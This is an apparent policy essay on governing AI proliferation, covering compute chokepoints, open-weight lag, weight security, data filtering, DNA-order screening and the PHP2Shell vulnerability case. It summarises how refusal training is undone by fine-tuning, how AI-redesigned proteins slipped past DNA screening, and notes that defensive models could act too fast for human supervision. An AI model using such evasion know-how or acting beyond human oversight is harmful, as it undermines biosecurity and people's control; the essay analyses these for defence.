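| Hard to substitute? | Partly | No | Partly |
| Held by few? | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Detectable? | Yes, in large data centres | No | Yes, in large data centres |
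| Possible to withhold? | Mostly | No | Mostly |

Compute remains a chokepoint for frontier AI. The leading developers need enormous data centres, nearly all the best chips depend on a few companies in the United States and allied countries, and Huawei is years behind. The strongest contrary evidence is that Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best American closed models by only about three months. But if Chinese developers depended on American chips and model outputs to stay that close, the small gap is better evidence that the United States applied its controls loosely than that compute doesn't matter. Large-scale distributed training or faster improvement in Chinese chips could change this conclusion.

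Compute is no longer a chokepoint for AI capabilities that are a year old. Open-weight models have usually matched closed ones within about six months, even in cybersecurity, and nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. Capabilities spread this quickly because a small number of companies, most of them Chinese, choose to publish their weights. Falling compute requirements explain little of it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, one that took 10^26 operations to train still takes 3.3 × 10^25 a year later, which few organisations can afford. If these companies stopped publishing their weights, new capabilities would still spread, but over several years.

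Compute is a partial chokepoint for running models at scale. One person with a downloaded model can do some harm with very little hardware, as the Firefox experiment suggests, but a government or company that wants to run millions of copies needs a large data centre, which others can see, or a supplier willing to rent one. Chinese chips weaken this control sooner than they weaken control over frontier training, because many copies of a model can run separately on weaker chips that would be inefficient when linked together to train a large model.

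## Governing AI without control over computing power

Compute no longer limits who can obtain a year-old AI capability, and eventually it could also no longer limit who can train a strong model from scratch. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a trend under which training a model as good as the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car in 2029. The summary of the podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* suggests that home computers may be able to train dangerous models within a decade or two.

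Compute thresholds would then catch few of the models that matter. Kembery notes that under the EU's rules, developers below the threshold mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe to release. A government could still influence the companies with the strongest models, the files they publish, the materials an attacker has to buy, and the defences of likely targets.

### Measuring dangerous capabilities

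A government needs to know which dangerous capabilities exist and when they will be widely available. For each one it needs a test, the date a leading company's model first passed it, and an estimate of how long open-weight models will take to do the same. Heim and Pilz call this interval the "critical period". They recommend that leading developers share their findings with governments.

Hacking is fairly easy to test because a simulated computer network closely resembles a real one. This lets Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the most capable models in cybersecurity. On general tests, the best open-weight model trails by about three months.

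Biological risks are harder to test, because the question is whether a model helps a person do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those needed to make a virus. Some could use AI models and the others only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the AI group did somewhat better on most individual steps. The results came out about six months after the trial, and developers had released stronger models by then. A careful trial can therefore take as long as the whole lead time, and officials may have to act on quicker and cruder tests.

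A measurement of AI capabilities can also become outdated without the release of a new model. Helen Toner warns in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that new techniques could suddenly make existing public models much better at hacking. The clearest sign that measurement has failed is an attack that uses a capability officials thought was still months away.

### Adaptation buffers

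Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the period before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner's argument depends on the difference between the frontier, meaning the best model at a given time, and a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Most worries about terrorists concern fixed capabilities, which get cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world where bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

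A government can lengthen the buffer by improving its forecasts, to start the buffer earlier, or by delaying open release, to end it later. Suppose officials predict a capability six months before a leading company achieves it, and open-weight models achieve it four months after the company does. Defenders then have ten months, compared with four without the forecast.

For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new AI capabilities into defensive software before attackers have them, and planning for recovery from large attacks. For biology, Toner's suggestions include stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for disease, and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these as examples.

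Some of this work can be done in a few months, since a software company can update a product in weeks. But a water utility that has to replace its control equipment may need several years to find the money and do the work. A buffer can therefore end before the most exposed organisations are any better protected. Toner accepts that the strategy could fail, particularly if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive at once.

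### Guarding weights and screening customers

A company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers can refuse customers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. It loses this control once anyone else has the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly.

The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) describes 38 ways of stealing weights and five levels of security. The lowest level is meant to stop amateurs and the highest to stop the most capable state agencies. Reaching the highest would probably require help from a government's security services.

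Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposes capping the data that can leave the servers, which would slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large. Suppose the weights occupy one terabyte and customers make a million requests a day, each answered with four kilobytes of text. The answers add up to four gigabytes a day. With a cap at that level, even a thief who used the entire allowance would need 250 days to copy the weights. Images and video would require a much higher cap, which would weaken the protection.

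AI companies can screen customers much as governments license gun buyers, giving ordinary users a model that refuses dangerous requests and approved security teams fuller access. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that OpenAI restricts its cybersecurity models but opened them to open-source projects through a programme called Patch the Planet. The programme led to the discovery of a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. However, Calif, the security firm that found the flaw, said it had used only generally available models, so screening customers for the restricted ones would not have stopped an equally skilled criminal from finding it.

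Customers can also give false identities or split a suspicious task among several accounts. Refusing a customer matters much less once an open-weight model can do the same job, so screening delays access to each capability by a few months. To tell whether screening works, a company would have to check for rejected customers who return under other names.

### Filtering training data

Open-weight models need safeguards that still work after the weights are public. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with a little more training. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the data before training, so that the model never learns it.

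For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, after removing documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a list of suspicious terms to pick out documents, which a second program then checked. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats, roughly the length of 2,000 books. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards.

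The protection has a large gap, because the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine might recover much of what the filter removed. Larger models may also be better at working out missing facts from related ones, which experiments on small models cannot show.

Filtering seems to work less well for hacking. Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so filtering reduced the new model's improvement by about a sixth.

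This is probably because hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot's customers want. Making a pathogen depends more on specialised knowledge that few customers need, so a developer can leave it out at little commercial cost. A rule requiring filtering would therefore be easier to justify for biology than for hacking.

### Rules for releasing weights

A government could require outside tests before a company publishes a model's weights, because publication can't be reversed. Testers would have to try to remove the safeguards, as malicious users will, and not only test the version the company intends people to use. If the model failed, the company could keep it on its own servers until defenders had caught up.

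A rule binds only the developers within a government's reach, and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. An American rule that delayed Amazon's Ergo would deprive attackers of little, because they can download the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. It would also send some legitimate users to Kimi. American courts may also treat model weights as speech, as some have treated source code.

For now, few companies can afford to train such models and give them away, so a joint American and Chinese rule could have a large effect. That effect would shrink if training became cheap, because small groups working under false names could publish models, as the designers of the FGC-9 published plans for a gun. Regulators could still ask large hosting sites to remove a model, but copies would remain elsewhere.

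### Regulating developers as organisations

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI companies as organisations instead of regulating individual models. The rules would apply to companies above a certain size, which lawmakers could measure by how much a company spends on AI research and development. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank's overall controls without approving each loan.

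Regulating companies rather than individual models covers risks that compute thresholds for models miss. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or secure its weights poorly. It can also greatly improve a model after the training that counts toward the threshold. Small companies avoid the paperwork, and lawmakers don't have to guess how much training compute will make a model dangerous in three years.

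Three American states have partly adopted the idea:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.
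- Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California's law still relies on compute, because its main duties apply only to a company that earns more than $500 million a year and has trained a model above the law's compute threshold. If better algorithms let a rich company train a dangerous model with less compute, it could fall outside the law. Removing the compute condition would fix this but would also cover rich companies that do nothing dangerous, unless coverage also depended on their AI spending.

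It is too early to judge results. A useful test will be whether companies tell regulators about incidents before the press reports them. A $1 million fine is also small for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, at 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

If compute no longer limited who could train models, these laws would miss the small groups that officials would worry about most. They would still give governments early warning, because the largest companies would, by Heim and Pilz's reasoning, keep reaching new capabilities first. AI Frontiers proposes relying more on institutions that already regulate particular uses, citing the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization as models. These institutions can act regardless of who built an AI system, but only once someone uses it in a regulated product or service.

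### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to make a virus from a published genetic sequence needs the physical DNA. Most laboratories order it from companies that synthesise it, and those companies can check what they are making:

1. The customer sends a sequence, and the company compares it with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins.
2. If part of it matches, staff ask who the customer is and why they need it.
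3. The company refuses the order if the answer is unsatisfactory, and may tell the authorities.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is useful whether the customer's instructions came from a textbook, a colleague or an AI model. The main manufacturers formed a consortium in 2009 to screen orders voluntarily. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. The Trump administration ordered a revision of the framework in May 2025.

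Synthetic DNA is a better chokepoint, judged by the five questions, than compute is for old AI capabilities. Most people would find it hard to replace, although a skilled laboratory can assemble long sequences from very short pieces. It has dozens of suppliers rather than a handful, but each one sees the sequence it makes. Its main weakness is that laboratories can buy small machines that synthesise DNA on site, so the check has to be built into a machine that its owner may alter.

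Screening by DNA suppliers has worked less well in practice than in theory. In a test led by MIT researchers, Rey Edison and colleagues ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, using simple tricks to disguise them. The researchers had taken precautions to make the fragments harmless. Thirty-six suppliers sent them, which showed that many companies did not screen orders or were easy to fool.

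AI can also help customers disguise an order for dangerous DNA. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar but their shapes stayed similar. Some screening programs missed many of the redesigned versions. After an update, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to still work.

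Suppose an attacker submits 20 such designs and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 46 per cent.

The attacker would also trigger about 19 alarms. The attempt is very risky if suppliers share these alarms with one another and the police, but if each supplier just refuses the order, the attacker can keep trying. Reporting rules may therefore matter as much as the quality of the software.

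An attacker with a working design for a virus still needs skill and equipment to turn DNA into the virus, produce it and spread it. Cyberattacks have no comparable physical step, so governments have to rely more on making targets harder to attack.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to look for weaknesses. In the best-documented case so far, Calif and others found flaws in PHP in 2026, now known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run programs on a web server without a password.

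- **2024.** Researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP. Nobody could exploit them, so they went unfixed, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*.
- **August 2026.** Calif identified a critical flaw with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* says that researchers had working attacks in two weeks. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found both flaws independently some weeks later, using Google and OpenAI models.
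- **August to October.** PHP's maintainers prepared fixes. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the company describes two months of coordination with firms such as Wiz and Cloudflare so that protections would be ready before the announcement.
- **17 October.** Amazon detected the first known attempt to use the flaws, four days before the fixes came out (Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*).
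- **19 to 21 October.** Details reportedly leaked, as Tredger (2026), in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*, describes. British and EU cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, and many websites went dark.
- **21 October.** PHP released the fixes. Large-scale attempts began soon afterwards, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, and reached the millions by the next day, according to Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*.
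- **28 October.** Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries.
- **23 November.** Researchers had found a related flaw that reopened the same route of attack (Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

Millions of attempts produced few known break-ins. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that attackers succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers. Whittaker attributes the low number of break-ins to the two months of secrecy, which largely held and let the biggest hosting companies protect themselves first, and adds that the flaws were hard to exploit. The true number may be higher, because victims can take months to notice a break-in.

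The flaw was repaired two months after its discovery, within a lead time of three to seven months. But that lead time gave no protection here, because anyone could pay to use the model that helped Calif. The outcome depended instead on the first people to find the flaw reporting it. Wiz found it independently, so a capable criminal group might have found it too. Whittaker thinks the earliest attackers either stole the details or worked them out themselves.

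The open-weight lag matters once a flaw has been fixed. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and the Firefox experiment suggests that an open-weight model can cheaply turn a fix into a working attack. Servers that nobody updates will eventually be exposed to anyone who can download such a model. Whittaker expects patching to continue for some time, because PHP is in so many products that their owners may not know they have it.

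Finding software bugs with AI still takes expertise. According to Constantin (2026), Calif said in *PHP2Shell* that its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model, and that no model could yet find every bug from simple prompts. This limits amateur attackers for now, but it also means that defenders cannot make themselves safe just by buying a subscription.

The shortage of people to repair flaws may prove the worst constraint. The PHP Foundation's director told Reuters that it had one full-time staff member, and Whittaker says bug reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same. Suppose AI finds ten serious flaws a month in a project that can repair four. After six months, 36 remain unrepaired, and somebody may leak or rediscover any of them. A longer lead time would not help unless the project also repaired flaws faster.

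OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity programme for defenders with few resources. It has also published a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds, in which the software's maintainers decide who learns of them first (Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). Access to models helps defenders find flaws and write fixes, but someone still has to check that a fix does not break millions of websites.

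### Nonproliferation, resilience and surveillance

Researchers disagree about how much effort should go into keeping dangerous models from spreading and how much into adapting to them. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, favour nonproliferation. As Toner describes it, their strategy is to track advanced chips, keep the weights of dangerous models secret, and build safeguards into models. They reason that some terrorists would use a weapon capable of killing thousands or millions if they could get it, and that a single success would be a catastrophe.

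Toner accepts nearly all of these premises but thinks permanent nonproliferation would be ineffective and would threaten freedom. Toner supports delaying open release for a year or two and thinks many who call for nonproliferation want little more than that.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, prioritises resilience over nonproliferation. They argue that nonproliferation depends on every developer complying, so a single leak can defeat it, and that it would concentrate the technology in a few companies. They would strengthen defences at the point of attack, for example in email systems that block fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. They also favour measures that are useful even if their forecasts about AI turn out wrong.

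The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even nuclear nonproliferation, which had a chokepoint, took decades of diplomacy, constant spending and sometimes military force. Nonproliferation without a chokepoint would still require that effort and spending, but would work less well.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues observe in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which models exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They therefore recommend complementing such controls with adaptation, which they define as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. Their framework covers ways to avoid a harmful use, defend against it, and repair the damage afterwards. For example, an election authority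 might warn voters about unverified recordings, detect fake ones, and have a procedure for rerunning a vote.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers a case in which adaptation fails. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. In a large population, a few people would want to, and no city could survive many attempts. Bostrom suggests that preventing this might require policing so thorough that the authorities could watch everybody continuously. In one version, people would wear devices with cameras and microphones. He acknowledges that such a system could make tyranny permanent, and presents it as a possible response to an extreme danger without recommending it for present conditions.

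Critics of nonproliferation fear that AI controls could lead to mass surveillance. A registry of large chip clusters would cover a limited number of owners, but enforcing a ban on running dangerous models on home computers would require monitoring everyone's computer. Heim and Wiblin discussed an alternative in which governments and large companies use their better models to detect and stop attacks. They found this unsettling too, because the models might act too fast for people to supervise them.

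The disagreement depends largely on whether one person with a model could cause a catastrophe without passing any other checkpoint. So far, hacking does not seem to make this possible, because victims can usually restore their systems and patch the flaw, although a long power or water outage could kill many people. Resilience is therefore a reasonable main strategy against hacking. Biology is the strongest case for nonproliferation, because an infection spreads by itself.

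### Where resilience is weakest

Vaccines show why Heim and Pilz worry about defence in biotechnology. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, but no regulator approved a fully tested vaccine until that December, almost eleven months later. Unlike software patches, vaccines also have to be manufactured and injected, and by the end of 2021 about half of the world's people had received the full initial course.

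The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the wait for a vaccine to 100 days. Even that would be slow, because ten cases would grow to about 200,000 in 100 days if infections doubled every week unchecked. Vaccine makers would also need to know the pathogen before they could start, so a general warning that AI models can help novices would not be enough.

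Other defences work without that knowledge. Good masks, cleaner indoor air and routine testing of wastewater can slow many diseases, natural or deliberate. Some are cheap. If a reusable respirator costs $30, equipping 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. But governments have to buy, store and maintain the equipment, and refitting the ventilation in a country's public buildings could take many years, so none of this can be done in three to seven months.

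Defenders in biology have some advantages beyond the lag between models. An attacker needs laboratory skill as well as instructions, and the trial with novices suggests that models from mid-2025 did little to provide that skill. Khan's customers had a similar problem with stolen centrifuge designs. Better models may reduce this difficulty, and AI that can direct laboratory robots could reduce it further.

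Narrow restrictions also seem most promising in biology. Filtering training data removes specialised knowledge with little effect on other users, and most attackers would need to buy DNA, which sellers could screen. Neither measure requires a government to monitor home computers. Together they could add years to an attacker's work, though nobody has measured this, and the same expert team could probably defeat both.

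Toner wrote in 2025 that models that help novices make known pathogens were already foreseeable, so the adaptation buffer for that capability had begun. A government that accepts this assessment has little reason to wait for a conclusive trial before stockpiling masks or requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders, since both would also help against other threats.
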